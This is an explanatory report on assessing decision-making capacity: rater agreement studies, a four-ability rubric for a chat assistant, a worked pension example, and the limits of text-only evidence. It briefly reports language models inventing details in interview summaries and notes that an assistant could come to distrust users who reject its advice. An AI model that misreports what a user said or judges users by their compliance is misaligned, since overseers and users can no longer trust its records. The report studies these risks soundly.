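A much larger study found kappas close to the later figure. Five experienced psychiatrists judged 555 videotaped interviews with 188 people with Alzheimer's disease. The interviews covered three decisions: appointing someone to make research decisions for them, joining a hypothetical drug trial, and joining a hypothetical brain surgery trial. Kappa for all five psychiatrists together was between 0.40 and 0.45. Kappas for individual pairs ranged from 0.17 to 0.64, so agreement depended heavily on which two psychiatrists were compared.

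Psychiatrists agreed better about capacity in schizophrenia. *Determining when impairment constitutes incapacity for informed consent in schizophrenia research* (Kim, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2007) used videos of 101 people, 90 of them with severe mental illness, who were considering a fairly low-risk drug trial. Group kappa for four psychiatrists was 0.69, and kappa for pairs ranged from 0.56 to 0.90. The researchers deliberately recruited people with a wide spread of ability, which would have raised kappa.

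### Reading a transcript

A psychiatrist judging capacity from a transcript has roughly the same evidence as a language model, except that the psychiatrist's transcript comes from an interview designed to test capacity. The Maudsley researchers sent transcripts of their MacCAT-T interviews to a panel of three psychiatrists and a psychologist. The panel's only training was a short discussion of the legal definition of capacity.

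The panel first assessed each patient from one interview alone. The average kappa across the panel and the interviewer was 0.60, and the lowest for any pair was 0.32. The panel then read the other interviewer's transcripts for the same patients, along with a summary of about 200 words giving the reason for admission, past contact with psychiatric services and any risk of harm. The average kappa rose to 0.84 and the lowest to 0.71. At least four of the five raters agreed on 53 of the 55 patients, up from 48.

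One of the panel's psychiatrists also scored the transcripts on the MacCAT-T. With the summaries, agreement with the interviewer rose from 0.59 to 0.81 for reasoning and from 0.46 to 0.82 for expressing a choice, but stayed at 0.86 for appreciation. The lack of change for appreciation is a little surprising, since a patient's history should help an assessor tell a delusion from an ordinary belief. Perhaps the questions about appreciation had already revealed most delusions.

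The summaries seem the most likely reason for the improvement, but the second set of transcripts also came from different interviews by a different interviewer, and the panel had already practised on the first set. A cleaner test would have given all the raters the same transcripts but only half of them the summaries.

Even if the summaries raised agreement, they may not have made the verdicts more accurate. A rater who reads that a patient arrived after a violent episode might lean towards incapacity whatever the patient says in the interview. If every rater leans the same way, kappa rises. A more charitable explanation is that the summaries gave the panel facts relevant to capacity that the interviewers already had. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

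Assessors working from transcripts alone agreed more about general medical patients than about psychiatric patients. Raymont, Buchanan and colleagues (2007), in *The inter-rater reliability of mental capacity assessments*, gave a panel transcripts of interviews with 40 acute medical inpatients and found an average kappa of 0.76. Each interview included the MacCAT-T and a second structured tool. One possible reason is that incapacity in medical patients often comes from confusion or memory loss, which shows in their answers. In psychiatric patients it more often depends on whether a belief is a symptom, and the reader may need the patient's history to judge that.

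| What the raters had | People judged | Kappa for the verdict | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate interviews | 55 psychiatric inpatients | 0.82 | Maudsley Hospital |
| Video | 29 people with mild Alzheimer's | 0.14 | Marson and colleagues, 1997 |
| Video, after applying legal standards | 21 people with mild or moderate Alzheimer's | 0.48 | Marson and colleagues, 2000 |
| Video | 188 people with Alzheimer's, three decisions | 0.40–0.45 | Study of 555 interviews |
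| Video | 101 people, mostly with severe mental illness | 0.69 | Kim, Appelbaum and colleagues |
| Transcript | 55 psychiatric inpatients | 0.60 | Maudsley Hospital |
| Transcript and summary | 55 psychiatric inpatients | 0.84 | Maudsley Hospital |
| Transcript | 40 medical inpatients | 0.76 | Raymont and colleagues |

Assessors in the table agreed better when they read a transcript than when they watched a video, but the difference may lie in the patients, because three of the four video studies involved Alzheimer's disease and neither transcript study did. Reading a transcript is unlikely to improve agreement by itself, since a video contains nearly everything in a transcript as well as the patient's face, voice and hesitations. None of these studies gave some raters a video and others a transcript of the same interview, so they don't show how much agreement assessors lose when they have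 only text.

### Why assessors disagree

After all the ratings were in, the Maudsley raters met with a lawyer to discuss the patients they had disagreed about. The main problem was how much inconsistency a patient can show before it counts as a failure of reasoning or appreciation. Suppose the user who wants to cash in a pension writes "most new businesses fail, and mine might too", and ten minutes later writes "this one can't fail". A lenient assessor would take the first remark as evidence that the user can appreciate the risk, while a strict one would say that someone who loses sight of the risk within ten minutes cannot use it to decide.

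Both readings fit the legal definition, which does not specify how steady a person's appreciation must be. More discussion does not always settle the matter either. Even with the summaries, the raters still disagreed about two of the 55 patients, and they did not reach a unanimous verdict on either one when they met.

In the study of 555 interviews, some assessors were also stricter overall than others. If strictness were the only difference, two psychiatrists might rank patients in the same order and disagree only about where to set the threshold, which an organisation could resolve by choosing one for everyone. But the psychiatrists in the study were only moderately consistent when they judged the same interview a second time. That inconsistency also causes disagreement between colleagues, and a shared threshold would not fix it.

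Perceptions of risk explain some of the variation. In another study, researchers randomly assigned 99 clinicians to watch a capacity interview about either a drug trial or a trial of brain surgery. The clinicians required more ability when they thought the trial was riskier, consistent with the sliding scale that Appelbaum defends. Clinicians who watched the same scenario still disagreed considerably, and nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians explained the disagreement.

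A more worrying influence is whether the patient agrees with the doctor. The Maudsley raters thought they had probably been readier to find capacity in patients who accepted treatment. *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients*, an earlier systematic review, lists refusal of treatment among the strongest risk factors for incapacity. People who do not believe they are ill often refuse treatment and may also lack appreciation, which could explain the association without any bias. But Marcó-García and colleagues report that some professionals treat refusal and incapacity as the same thing, an inference the law forbids in England and Wales. An assistant could easily acquire a similar bias by doubting users who reject its advice and trusting those who take it.

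The interview limits what raters can resolve. For the harder cases, the Maudsley panel wanted to ask questions outside the MacCAT-T and to see the patient again on another day. In one case, the panel could not tell whether a patient's odd phrasing was a symptom or came from speaking English as a second language. A follow-up question might have settled this, but raters working from a transcript cannot ask one.

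Disagreement is therefore probably concentrated among borderline patients. Raymont and colleagues divided their 40 patients into those every rater considered capable, those every rater considered incapable, and those on whom the raters disagreed. The third group fell between the other two in cognitive ability and in scores on the capacity tools. An average kappa hides this pattern because it combines near-certain judgments about most patients with judgments closer to guesswork about the rest.

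### What it means to agree with experts

A model's agreement with an expert on capacity is hard to interpret unless we know how well experts agree with each other about the same people, using the same information. For example, a kappa of 0.45 between a model and an expert would be about the same as the agreement between psychiatrists on the Alzheimer's videos, but well below the agreement between even the two raters who agreed least on the Maudsley transcripts with summaries.

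Using a single expert as the standard is risky too, because the same model could look excellent or nearly useless depending on which expert the developer chose. A model that reproduced every verdict of one of the five psychiatrists in the Alzheimer's study would have a kappa of 1 with that psychiatrist, but could have a kappa of 0.17 with a colleague.

When assessors disagree, researchers usually take a majority vote. Kim, Appelbaum and colleagues asked their psychiatrists to choose between definitely capable, probably capable, probably not capable and definitely not capable. They then merged the "definitely" and "probably" answers and counted a person as incapable if at least two of three psychiatrists said so. This produces a usable label for everyone, but two votes of "probably not capable" and one of "definitely capable" give the same label as three votes of "definitely not capable".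 A model tested only against the final labels would be marked wrong for giving the same answer as the dissenting psychiatrist.

Kim, Appelbaum and colleagues call their majority verdict a provisional standard, since no true gold standard exists. They also point out that the psychiatrists watched the same interviews that produced the MacCAT scores. If a delusion didn't come out in the interview, neither the score nor the verdict would reflect it, and the score would look more accurate than it was. The same could happen when a model is given the same transcript as the experts it is compared with.

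Trained assessors can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 patients lack capacity, and 10 of those 20 refuse treatment while the other 10 accept whatever the doctor recommends. If two assessors detect incapacity only in the 10 who refuse, both will judge the other 90 patients capable. Their kappa is 1, but each has a sensitivity of 50%. A model that copied their judgments would also have a kappa of 1 with each assessor, and it would miss the same 10 people.

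Finding such errors requires evidence from sources other than the raters, and there is little of it. Bilanakis and colleagues cite a British study in which most psychiatric patients who regained capacity approved, looking back, of the treatment they had received, even where doctors had overridden their wishes. This offers some reassurance about the decision to treat, but it is weaker evidence that the original capacity judgments were correct, since a patient who had capacity all along might also be glad of a treatment that worked.

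## Turning the four criteria into steps in a conversation

An assistant that follows a written procedure is easier to check than one that copies assessors' verdicts, because a verdict alone would not show which ability the user was judged to lack. The procedure here has five steps: name the decision, list the information relevant to it, give the user that information, test each ability, and record the evidence. It is based on the clinical method and English social care practice but has not been validated, and nobody yet knows how well it would work in a chat.

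Researchers have already used the four abilities to assess financial decisions. *The WALLET Study* describes the Lichtenberg Financial Decision-making Rating Scale, which looks for choice, understanding, appreciation and reasoning in a real financial decision the person is making. It also covers the person's financial situation, psychological vulnerability and exposure to undue influence. *Financial judgment determination in adults with ADHD* describes an interview built on the same four abilities. But these tools normally depend on a human interviewer. According to *A scoping review of financial decision-making measures in midlife and beyond*, every study that used the Lichtenberg scale had an examiner give it to adults aged 60 or over.

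### Naming the decision

Suppose the user with the pension is 58 and wants to spend all £80,000 of it on a wood-fired sauna on a trailer, to hire out at beaches. The decision is whether to withdraw the whole £80,000 now and put it into this business. "Managing money" would be too broad a description, because someone who struggles with bills can still be able to decide about a pension. Treating the withdrawal and the business as separate decisions would be too narrow, because the user is only withdrawing the money to buy the sauna. English courts have taken a similar approach to where a person lives and what care they receive there, and the *Mental Capacity Assessments Practice Guide* (2026), a questioning tool for social care staff, advises assessors to consider treating those two as a single decision.

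When the assistant names the decision, it should leave out any suspected cause. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report September 2026 The Wider Context* (2026) describes a case in which an expert settled on a diagnosis before looking at how the man made decisions. The judge held that the expert had interpreted the man's decision-making in light of the diagnosis, and found that the man did have capacity to conduct the proceedings. An assistant that starts from a user's four nights without sleep could make the same mistake and treat ordinary enthusiasm as mania.

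### Listing the relevant information

39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Guidance Note* (2026) lists the information the courts have treated as relevant to common health and welfare decisions. The practice guide arranges such lists in three columns: the information, the help an assessor could give, and sample questions.

Its section on property and money is less settled than the others, because no court has laid down a definitive list. The guide suggests covering income and assets, bills and spending, and any property or large sums. These topics suit an assessment of everyday finances better than one of a single large withdrawal. One sample question asks what the person would do with £35 if they had a £34.50 bill to pay and wanted jeans costing £29. A good answer suggests that they can budget, but reveals little about whether they can decide to empty a pension. In July, 39 Essex Chambers'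 *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) announced newer professional guidance from the Association of Lifetime Lawyers on managing property and financial affairs.

A designer would therefore have to write the list for the pension. In the guide's layout, it might look like this:

| Relevant information | Help the assistant can give | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Tax will take part of the money | Work out the bill: about £11,400, leaving about £68,600 | How much do you expect to reach your account? |
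| The pension will be gone | Point out that only the state pension, from 67, would remain | What would you live on at 70? |
| The business could fail and take the money with it | Explain how often new businesses close, and what this one would cost to run | If it closed after a year, what would that mean for you? |
| There are other ways to pay for it | Compare a smaller withdrawal, a loan, and two withdrawals in different tax years | What else did you consider? |
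| The user could wait | Explain that the pension would stay invested and might rise or fall | What would change if you left it for a month? |

The figures are for a user who pays tax at English rates and has no other income this year. An assistant would have to ask about both.

The list should include only what the decision depends on, because a longer list makes the test harder. Under the practice guide, people deciding where to live need to know that someone must pay the rent, but not the details. Similarly, the user needs to know that tax will take a sizeable part of the pension, but not how the tax bands work.

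### Giving the information before asking about it

As in the clinic, the model gives the user the relevant information before asking questions. The practice guide notes that many people with no cognitive impairment struggle with money, so a user who has never heard of the tax bill may only need to be told about it.

The options presented to the person have to be real ones. The guide cites a case about a woman who wanted to leave a nursing home and return to her bungalow. The local authority had not worked out the full package of support she might have had at home, and the judge found that this undermined the experts' assessment of her capacity. She should have been comparing the nursing home with living at home with support, rather than with little or no support.

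An assistant that offers only "cash it all in or leave it alone" would make a similar mistake. Taking half the pension before the tax year ends on 5 April and half afterwards would cut the total tax from about £11,400 to about £7,000, provided the user had no other income in either year. Hearing about this option would help a capable user too, which is a good reason to do this step thoroughly even when the doubt about capacity is slight.

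### Testing each ability

The assistant can rate each ability 0, 1 or 2, as in the MacCAT-T, and should keep the ratings separate. Vossberg and colleagues found that people with early-stage Alzheimer's disease did significantly worse than healthy controls in understanding, but not in the other three abilities. For the wording of questions, the practice guide repeats advice to avoid "why", which can sound accusatory, and to prefer "what", "how" or "tell me", although several of its own sample questions begin with "why".

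The natural test of **understanding** is teach-back, in which the assistant asks the user to explain the main facts, for example "How much do you expect to reach your account, and what will be left in the pension?" An answer that gets those facts right in the user's own words is good evidence of understanding. The most likely mistake is to accept copied text as that evidence. Unlike a patient answering aloud in an interview, a chat user can paste the assistant's explanation back or get another AI system to rephrase it.

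An answer is harder to copy from the conversation when the follow-up question is about something the assistant has not spelled out. *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer's Disease* describes a similar item in the reasoning part of the MacCAT-T, where the assessor checks whether the patient can name consequences that the disclosure left out. If the assistant has mentioned only that the pension will be empty, it could ask, "What would you live on at 70?" Scrolling up to check a figure is not a failure, though, because people often use notes for financial decisions.

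**Appreciation.** The question is "If the business closed after a year, what would that mean for you?" It is good evidence of appreciation if the user talks about failure as something that could happen to them. The most likely mistake is to read reasonable disagreement as a lack of appreciation, and an English case shows how easily this happens.

Sudiksha Thirumalesh was 19 and had a rare mitochondrial disease. Her doctors believed she was close to death, but she did not accept this and wanted experimental treatment abroad. She said she wanted to "die trying to live". Two psychiatrists thought she had capacity. The judge disagreed, reasoning that a person who does not believe information cannot use or weigh it. In 2024, after her death, the Court of Appeal overturned the decision. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity* explains that the court held disbelief to be relevant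 to capacity but not decisive. One of the psychiatrists had not considered her beliefs delusional, because they were understandably based on the views of people she loved and trusted.

This makes a low rating harder to justify for the pension than for a medical treatment. Sudiksha's doctors agreed about what was going to happen to her, but there is no such consensus about how a mobile sauna business will do. A user can accept the failure rate for new businesses and still reasonably disagree about how much it applies to this one. The user may also distrust the source. Kupsch and colleagues found that some instruments include a question about whether the patient distrusts medical staff, and a user who writes "I don't believe your numbers" may have gotten wrong numbers from an assistant before.

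Practical Ethics' *court rules that patients have a right to disbelieve doctors* (2024), a commentary on the case, goes further and argues that Sudiksha's beliefs came from her desire to survive and therefore expressed her autonomy. That is too generous as a general rule, because most denial serves some wish, so hardly any denial would count as evidence against appreciation. It seems better to ask what the belief is based on and whether anything could change it. The question "What makes your business different?" gives the user a chance to explain both.

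**Reasoning.** An assistant can ask the user to compare options with "What else did you consider, and what made you prefer this?" Reasons that lead to the choice are good evidence. The most likely mistake is to mark a user down for unusual values. "I'd rather be poor at 70 than spend ten more years in an office" is a good reason for a risky choice. In one of the instruments that Kupsch and colleagues reviewed, the assessor checks whether the reasons fit the person's own values, and an assistant could do the same by asking what matters most to the user. It should also avoid giving too much weight to style, since a long, well-organised argument may have come from another AI system and a capable person may write only four misspelt words.

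**Expressing a choice.** Just before drafting the letter, the assistant can ask "How much do you want to withdraw, and when?" and compare the answer with what the user wrote earlier. A clear choice that stays the same, or changes for a reason the user can give, is good evidence. The most likely mistake is treating any change of mind as a defect. Someone who switches to two withdrawals after learning about the tax has used the information as intended. Repeated reversals that the user cannot explain are more worrying. A user who writes "you decide" has not failed either. Kupsch and colleagues found that some instruments record whether people would prefer someone else to make the decision.

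For the pension, the ratings might be defined like this:

| Ability | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Explains the tax and the loss of the pension in their own words | Explains one but remains vague about the other | Gets both wrong, even after a simpler explanation |
| Appreciation | Accepts that the business could fail and describes what that would mean for them | Accepts it in general but avoids their own case | Denies that it could fail, for reasons that no evidence could affect |
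| Reasoning | Compares options and gives reasons that lead to the choice | Gives a relevant reason but compares nothing | Gives only reasons that point to a different choice |
| Expressing a choice | States a choice and keeps to it, or explains the change | Leaves the amount or timing unclear | Keeps reversing and cannot explain what changed |

Each ability also needs a fourth rating, "not assessed", for when the conversation contains no usable evidence about it. The assistant should also state whether it did not ask, the user did not answer, or the user copied the answer instead of using their own words.

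### Why reading along is not enough

An assistant could fill in this rubric passively, by rating what the user writes unprompted, or actively, by asking questions. One reason to prefer the passive method is that asking questions interrupts the user.

At the start of the pension conversation, before the model has asked anything, the user has expressed a choice, but only once. They have written nothing about tax, the chance of failure or the alternatives, because nobody needs to explain these things to get the name of a form. The model should therefore rate understanding, appreciation and reasoning as "not assessed".

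If the rubric offered only 0, 1 and 2, the assistant would have to score the user's understanding of the tax without evidence. By scoring 0, it would treat silence as inability, and by scoring 2, it would treat the presumption of capacity as though the user had demonstrated it. A 1 would be just as unfounded, because it means that the user partly understands the tax. "Not assessed" lets the assistant keep the presumption without implying that anyone has tested it.

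Passive assessment may also be biased against users. A user may well write "This can't lose" without prompting, and the remark stands out. People who accept that their business could fail have less reason to mention it while asking about a form. An assistant that only reads what users volunteer would collect more evidence of missing abilities than of intact ones, even if most of its users were capable.

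Evidence from psychiatry suggests that questioning makes a difference, but that a model may not ask enough questions. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, compared a Google model with a version trained on simulated interviews. Psychiatrists played the patients by text. They held back key facts, such as risk factors and earlier responses to treatment, until the model had built rapport and asked about them specifically. Both versions had the same detailed instructions to take a structured history, but the original took a median of 8 turns and the trained version took 60. Other psychiatrists, who did not know which version they were reading, gave the trained version a higher overall score in 76.7% of the matched pairs.

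Training may have made the questions better as well as more numerous, so the extra turns may not explain the whole difference. The trained model left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of a separate set of simulated interviews, so a designer cannot assume that telling an assistant to "assess the user's understanding" will make it do so. Checking a user's capacity to make one decision should take far fewer questions than a psychiatric history, perhaps four and a few follow-ups, and a designer could fairly easily verify afterwards that the assistant had asked all four.

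### Recording the evidence

The assistant should record the user's exact words beside each rating, along with the question that prompted them and the information it had given beforehand. A reviewer can then disagree with the rating without reconstructing the conversation.

Exact quotations also protect against invention. Schmidgall and colleagues had raters look for details the model had made up, including summaries saying that a patient had confirmed or denied symptoms nobody had discussed. The raters found invented details in 5 of the untrained model's 60 conversations and 1 of the trained model's 60, a difference that could be due to chance. In a capacity record, the equivalent would be writing "user accepts the risk of failure" when that risk never came up. If the assistant has no quotation to support a rating, the rating should be "not assessed".

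### The pension case, twice

Two hypothetical users, Martin and Carol, are both 58. Each has the £80,000 pension and the plan for a sauna, and mentions four nights without sleep. The assistant gives both the information in the list and says it has some questions before it drafts the letter.

| Ability | What Martin writes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Pastes back the assistant's own sentence about tax | Not assessed (copied) |
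| Understanding, when asked what he would live on at 70 | "State pension and whatever work I can get. I'll have 68 and a half grand to spend now and that's it, pot's empty." | 2 |
| Appreciation | "I'd be skint and too old for anyone to hire. Loads of these fold. I reckon mine won't, but I would say that." | 2 |
| Reasoning | "Half the money only gets me a knackered trailer. Not borrowing, my dad lost a house that way. I'd rather be broke at 70 than wonder about it." | 2 |
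| Expressing a choice | Asks for everything now, then writes: "Actually half now, half after 5 April. Trailer's not ready till May and it saves me four and a half grand." | 2 |

Martin's plan may well be bad. He has mentioned no customers, and he rejects a loan because of something that happened to his father. But he knows what he is risking, accepts that he could lose it, and has reasons that lead to his choice. His change of mind also suggests that he can decide, because he connects it to the tax and the delivery date. The assistant never finds out why he has not slept, but it does not need to, because he seems able to decide.

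| Ability | What Carol writes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | "About £68,600 after tax. Nothing left in the pension, so just the state one later on." | 2 |
| Appreciation | "It won't close. Those figures are about other people." | 1 for now |
| Appreciation, when asked what makes her business different | "I've been shown how it turns out. If nobody books, that's part of how it works." | 0 |
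| Reasoning | "It can't lose, so money sitting in a pension is wasted. A loan would only cost me interest." | 2 |
| Expressing a choice | Asks for everything now, and confirms it when asked again | 2 |

Carol's arithmetic is slightly better than Martin's. Her first answer about failure could be bravado, so the assistant asks another question before choosing a rating. If she had replied that she had run a sauna for six years and already had forty bookings, she would be disagreeing about the odds, as people who start businesses usually do. Instead, she treats even a lack of customers as a sign of success, so it is hard to imagine what could change her mind.

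The rating of 0 still depends on what she means by "I've been shown", which could refer to a revelation or to a forecast from her accountant. The assistant should ask who showed her before it relies on the rating.

Her reasoning gets a 2 because her choice follows from her belief. A stricter assessor might give it a 1 because she never considers a bad year, but that would count the same belief against her twice. Her ratings raise serious doubt about her appreciation, for this decision and on this evening. They do not establish that she lacks capacity, because the assistant cannot tell whether an impairment caused her answer and has nobody else to ask.

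### What does not carry over from the clinic

A doctor knows when the decision is due, because treatment normally doesn't start until the patient consents. A chat has no such agreed point. Martin might just be curious, or he might have posted the form an hour ago. The nearest equivalent is probably when the user asks for help with a step that is hard to undo, such as writing the letter to the provider.

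The user also has no duty to answer. Patients can refuse too, and the practice guide suggests explaining to them that taking part makes the assessor more likely to find them able to decide. This is a weak argument for someone who wants a letter and could get it from another assistant in a minute. If Martin writes "just give me the form", the ratings stay at "not assessed", because impatience is not evidence of incapacity.

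The assistant's own mistakes can also distort its ratings, because it both explains the facts and tests whether the user understands them. Suppose it tells Martin that only a quarter of the pension is taxable, when in fact a quarter is usually tax-free. He would expect about £78,500 and receive about £68,600. He would get a 2 for understanding if he repeated the wrong figure, but might get a 0 if he knew the rules and corrected the assistant. The assistant should therefore check its facts against an official source before asking anything, and check again if the user corrects it. If it finds a mistake later, it should withdraw every rating that depended on it.

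Finally, the user did not ask for a test. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) proposes a system in which the patient would at least know about the conversation in advance. A doctor talks to the patient and introduces a language model, which then discusses the treatment with them. The model writes a report that can flag signs that the patient lacks understanding or capacity, or isn't choosing voluntarily, and the doctor reviews it before confirming consent. Martin and Carol have no doctor to introduce the questions or review the answers.

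The practice guide requires assessors to tell people, in terms they will understand, that they are assessing their capacity. Teach-back questions disguised as friendly conversation would not meet that standard. The assistant could write, "This is hard to undo, so before I draft the letter I'd like to check that you're in a position to decide. Your answers may affect how I help." This is honest and lets the user decline. But a user determined to get the letter would also learn that some answers will work better than others, and someone in Carol's position may be able to guess which ones.

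## What goes wrong when the only evidence is text

Carol's most worrying answer was "I've been shown how it turns out." A clinician in the room would have heard how fast she said it, seen whether she could keep still, and perhaps asked her sister if she always talks like this. An assistant has only the sentence and can't verify that Carol wrote it.

Judging capacity from text can fail in four ways. The text may omit signs of the person's state. The assistant may lack the facts it needs to interpret what it reads, or the text may give a false impression of whoever sent it. The assistant may also have influenced the person's answers. These errors can lead it to overestimate or underestimate capacity, so making it more suspicious would fix some of them and make others worse.

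### Signs that never reach the text

In mania, people often speak fast, loudly and without letting anyone interrupt. In depression, they may speak slowly and take a long time to answer. Zaher, Ahrens and colleagues (2026), in *Speech and Language Markers of Bipolar Disorder*, point out that these changes are among the criteria for diagnosing the two states. Typing removes nearly all of these signs, and the assistant can't see the user's face, clothes or level of alertness either. *Remote consultations in prison mental healthcare in England* mentions concerns that clinicians may miss body odour and agitation even on a video call, and Kitzinger and Tallon (2023) quote guidance that social workers should normally assess capacity in person.

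These losses mostly produce false negatives. A drowsy user can get a 2 for understanding by answering one question well, and a user too agitated to weigh anything for long can still type a clear comparison of two options and get a 2 for reasoning. To find these errors, an evaluator could show some assessors videos of interviews and give others the transcripts, then look for interviewees whom only the video group judges incapable.

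Response time is a partial exception, because a chat service can record it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that pauses in speech were enough to predict the severity of thought disorder (disorganised thinking that shows in how a person talks) in three datasets. But in a spoken conversation someone is waiting for the answer, while a chat user can do something else before replying. A user who takes four minutes to reply may be struggling with the question or may just be busy.

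*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a reader of transcripts misses. An actor played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia in three interviews. Ten language models read the transcripts, while 108 clinicians, mostly early in their careers, watched the videos. Both groups rated 100 symptoms as present, absent or not assessable, and three senior psychiatrists set the reference standard. GPT-5.1, one of the two most accurate models, got 72% of ratings right, compared with an average of 68% for the clinicians. In the mania interview, it got 76% right and the clinicians got 68%.

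Nine of the symptoms, such as restlessness and blunted affect, depend on watching the patient. Across the three interviews, GPT-5.1 rated these "not assessable" 17 out of 27 times, which is sensible given that it couldn't see the patients. In the schizophrenia interview, it got none of the nine right. The clinicians tended to make the opposite mistake, rating symptoms as present or absent when the experts thought the interview didn't provide enough information. The model's caution is encouraging for a rubric that includes "not assessed", but one interview per condition is too few for the exact percentages to be reliable.

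### What the words show on their own

Models can pick up a good deal from what people say, especially when someone has asked the right questions. *Assessing dimensions of thought disorder with large language models* (Pugh, Chandler and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on transcripts of 26 people with schizophrenia and 25 healthy people telling the story of Cinderella and explaining how to do laundry. The best average correlation with experts' ratings of thought disorder was 0.49 for Cinderella and 0.69 for laundry. Ratings also varied between runs, and at GPT-3.5's default setting, its scores for the same Cinderella story differed by an average of more than two points on a seven-point scale. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, newer models reached a correlation of about 0.80 with researchers' ratings of symptom severity. Those transcripts came from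 structured interviews about symptoms, which probably made the task easier.

*Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores* (Chen, Horga and Escola, 2026) shows the effect of the interview most clearly. An OpenAI model rated 24 symptoms in people at high risk of schizophrenia, each from 1 (absent) to 7. The patients' true average total was 38. The model's average was 36 from structured interviews and 28 from open-ended conversations. A person with no symptoms scores 24, so the model picked up about 4 of the 14 points above the minimum from the open-ended conversations. It underrated anxiety, depression, guilt, suspiciousness and hallucinations, presumably because many patients didn't bring them up. An ordinary chat about a pension form is much more like an open-ended conversation than a structured interview.

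The evidence on mania, which matters for the pension case, is weaker. In *Machine Learning Classification of Bipolar Disorder Across Mood States*, Yamaguchi, Kano and colleagues (2026) recorded 61 people with bipolar disorder and 99 healthy people in Japan. Their system distinguished patients from healthy people with an AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was not significantly better than chance at distinguishing patients with manic or mixed symptoms from patients who were currently well (AUC 0.60), but this comparison included only 36 people and could easily have missed a real difference.

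Between 96% and 98% of the statistically significant features in that study came from the sound of the voice, but so did about 94% of the features the researchers started with, so the result is weaker evidence against text than it appears. The language features measured things like sentence structure and emotional vocabulary, not whether a belief made sense. A model that reads for meaning might do better, as GPT-5.1 did with the acted mania interview. Zaher and colleagues reviewed 43 studies and concluded that the evidence is not yet good enough to detect changes of state in bipolar disorder. They excluded written material such as social media posts because people may have edited it, and people may edit chat messages too.

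*Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults* (Gautam, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) did use typed conversations to screen for cognitive decline. A chatbot interviewed 153 Americans aged 55 or over about their lives. The best model correctly classified 23 of the 31 people in the test group, but answering "no decline" every time would have got 20 right. The study also defined decline by whether people believed they were declining. Someone with dementia who has no idea that anything is wrong would therefore count as healthy, even though an assistant most needs to notice such people. Models that used questionnaires, cognitive tasks and personality measures did better than those that used the conversations.

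Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues go further in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* and argue that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. An agitated user and a calm one can write similar things, and the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least. The studies above suggest that text carries more information about mental state than this argument implies, at least in a structured interview, but none of them measured capacity. A model that identified every symptom correctly would still have to determine whether those symptoms stopped the person from making the decision in question.

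### Facts the assistant does not have

Carol may write like this every week. Without a baseline, an assistant could mistake a habitually exuberant person for a manic one, or fail to notice a change when an accountant who normally sends four words writes three cheerful paragraphs. These errors mainly affect judgments of appreciation and reasoning. If the rating changed after the assessor read the person's older messages, that would reveal the error. In one study that Zaher and colleagues reviewed, a classification method could separate mania from normal mood within a single patient but not across several, which hints at how much a baseline matters.

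Collateral information would help an assistant interpret what Carol believes. Her sister, for example, might know that the person who "showed" Carol was an accountant with a spreadsheet. The Maudsley panel agreed more often after reading short patient histories, but an assistant usually has nothing equivalent.

An assistant that sees only text also has no direct evidence of what the user has drunk or taken, or whether they are ill. *The role of telehealth models, including teleneuropsychology, in assessing decision-making capacity* lists delirium as one cause of fluctuating capacity. Delirium is a sudden state of confusion, often due to physical illness, in which people can have lucid spells. A user who explains the tax bill well during a lucid spell gets a 2 for understanding, but may be unable to follow the same explanation an hour later. An assistant could check for this by asking again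 after a break. It could also ask about drink or illness, although a delirious person may not know that they are delirious.

Someone else may be in the room without the assistant knowing. *Consultant psychiatrists' experience of the impact of the COVID-19 pandemic* includes psychiatrists' accounts of remote consultations where patients had friends present. On video, a psychiatrist has some chance of noticing. In a chat, Carol's business partner could dictate every answer, and the assistant would be rating the partner's abilities instead of Carol's. All four ratings could be too high, and the assistant would also miss the pressure on her. A sudden change in spelling or knowledge of pensions might reveal the partner's involvement, but a change like that might equally mean that a nephew is typing for someone with arthritis.

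### Text that gives the wrong impression

Some text is misleading even when the assistant reads every word correctly.

| What the assistant reads | Ability it distorts | Likely error | How it might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction or role-play | Appreciation | False positive if it treats a character's delusion as the user's; false negative if it dismisses a real plan as a story | The user says which parts are real when asked |
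| Irony | Appreciation | False positive | "Can't possibly fail, obviously" appears next to a careful budget |
| Second-language or dialect writing | Understanding, reasoning | False positive | Answers improve in the user's usual language or dialect |
| Neurodivergent style, such as very literal or very detailed answers | Appreciation, reasoning | False positive | The relevant facts are all there, in an unexpected order or tone |
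| Religious or minority beliefs | Appreciation | False positive | The user has held the belief for years, and others share it |
| Text polished by another AI | Any, but mainly appreciation and reasoning | Either | Unpolished replies to follow-up questions read very differently |
| Several people on one account | Expressing a choice | False positive | Apparent reversals come with different ages, jobs or families |

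The best evidence concerns people speaking a second language. Illingworth, Pahar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Utility of Automated and Pen‐And‐Paper Cognitive Assessment Tools*, tested systems for detecting cognitive impairment on 200 healthy adults recruited through Somali, Chinese and South Asian community centres in Yorkshire. They answered spoken questions in English. A language model working from the transcripts correctly classified 88% of healthy English monolinguals, but only 50% to 56% of people in each of the four community groups. A system that analysed their voices did better, at 64% to 95%.

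One participant, asked for words beginning with P, offered "book", "bravo" and "bank". Somali and Arabic have no p sound, so these answers may reflect pronunciation, but in a transcript they look like a failure to follow a simple instruction. Typed chat would avoid this mistake and speech recognition errors. All the participants were healthy, so the study measures only false positives, and a system that called everyone healthy would have scored perfectly. Even so, a text-based judge that wrongly flags about half of the healthy people in a community is of no use to that community.

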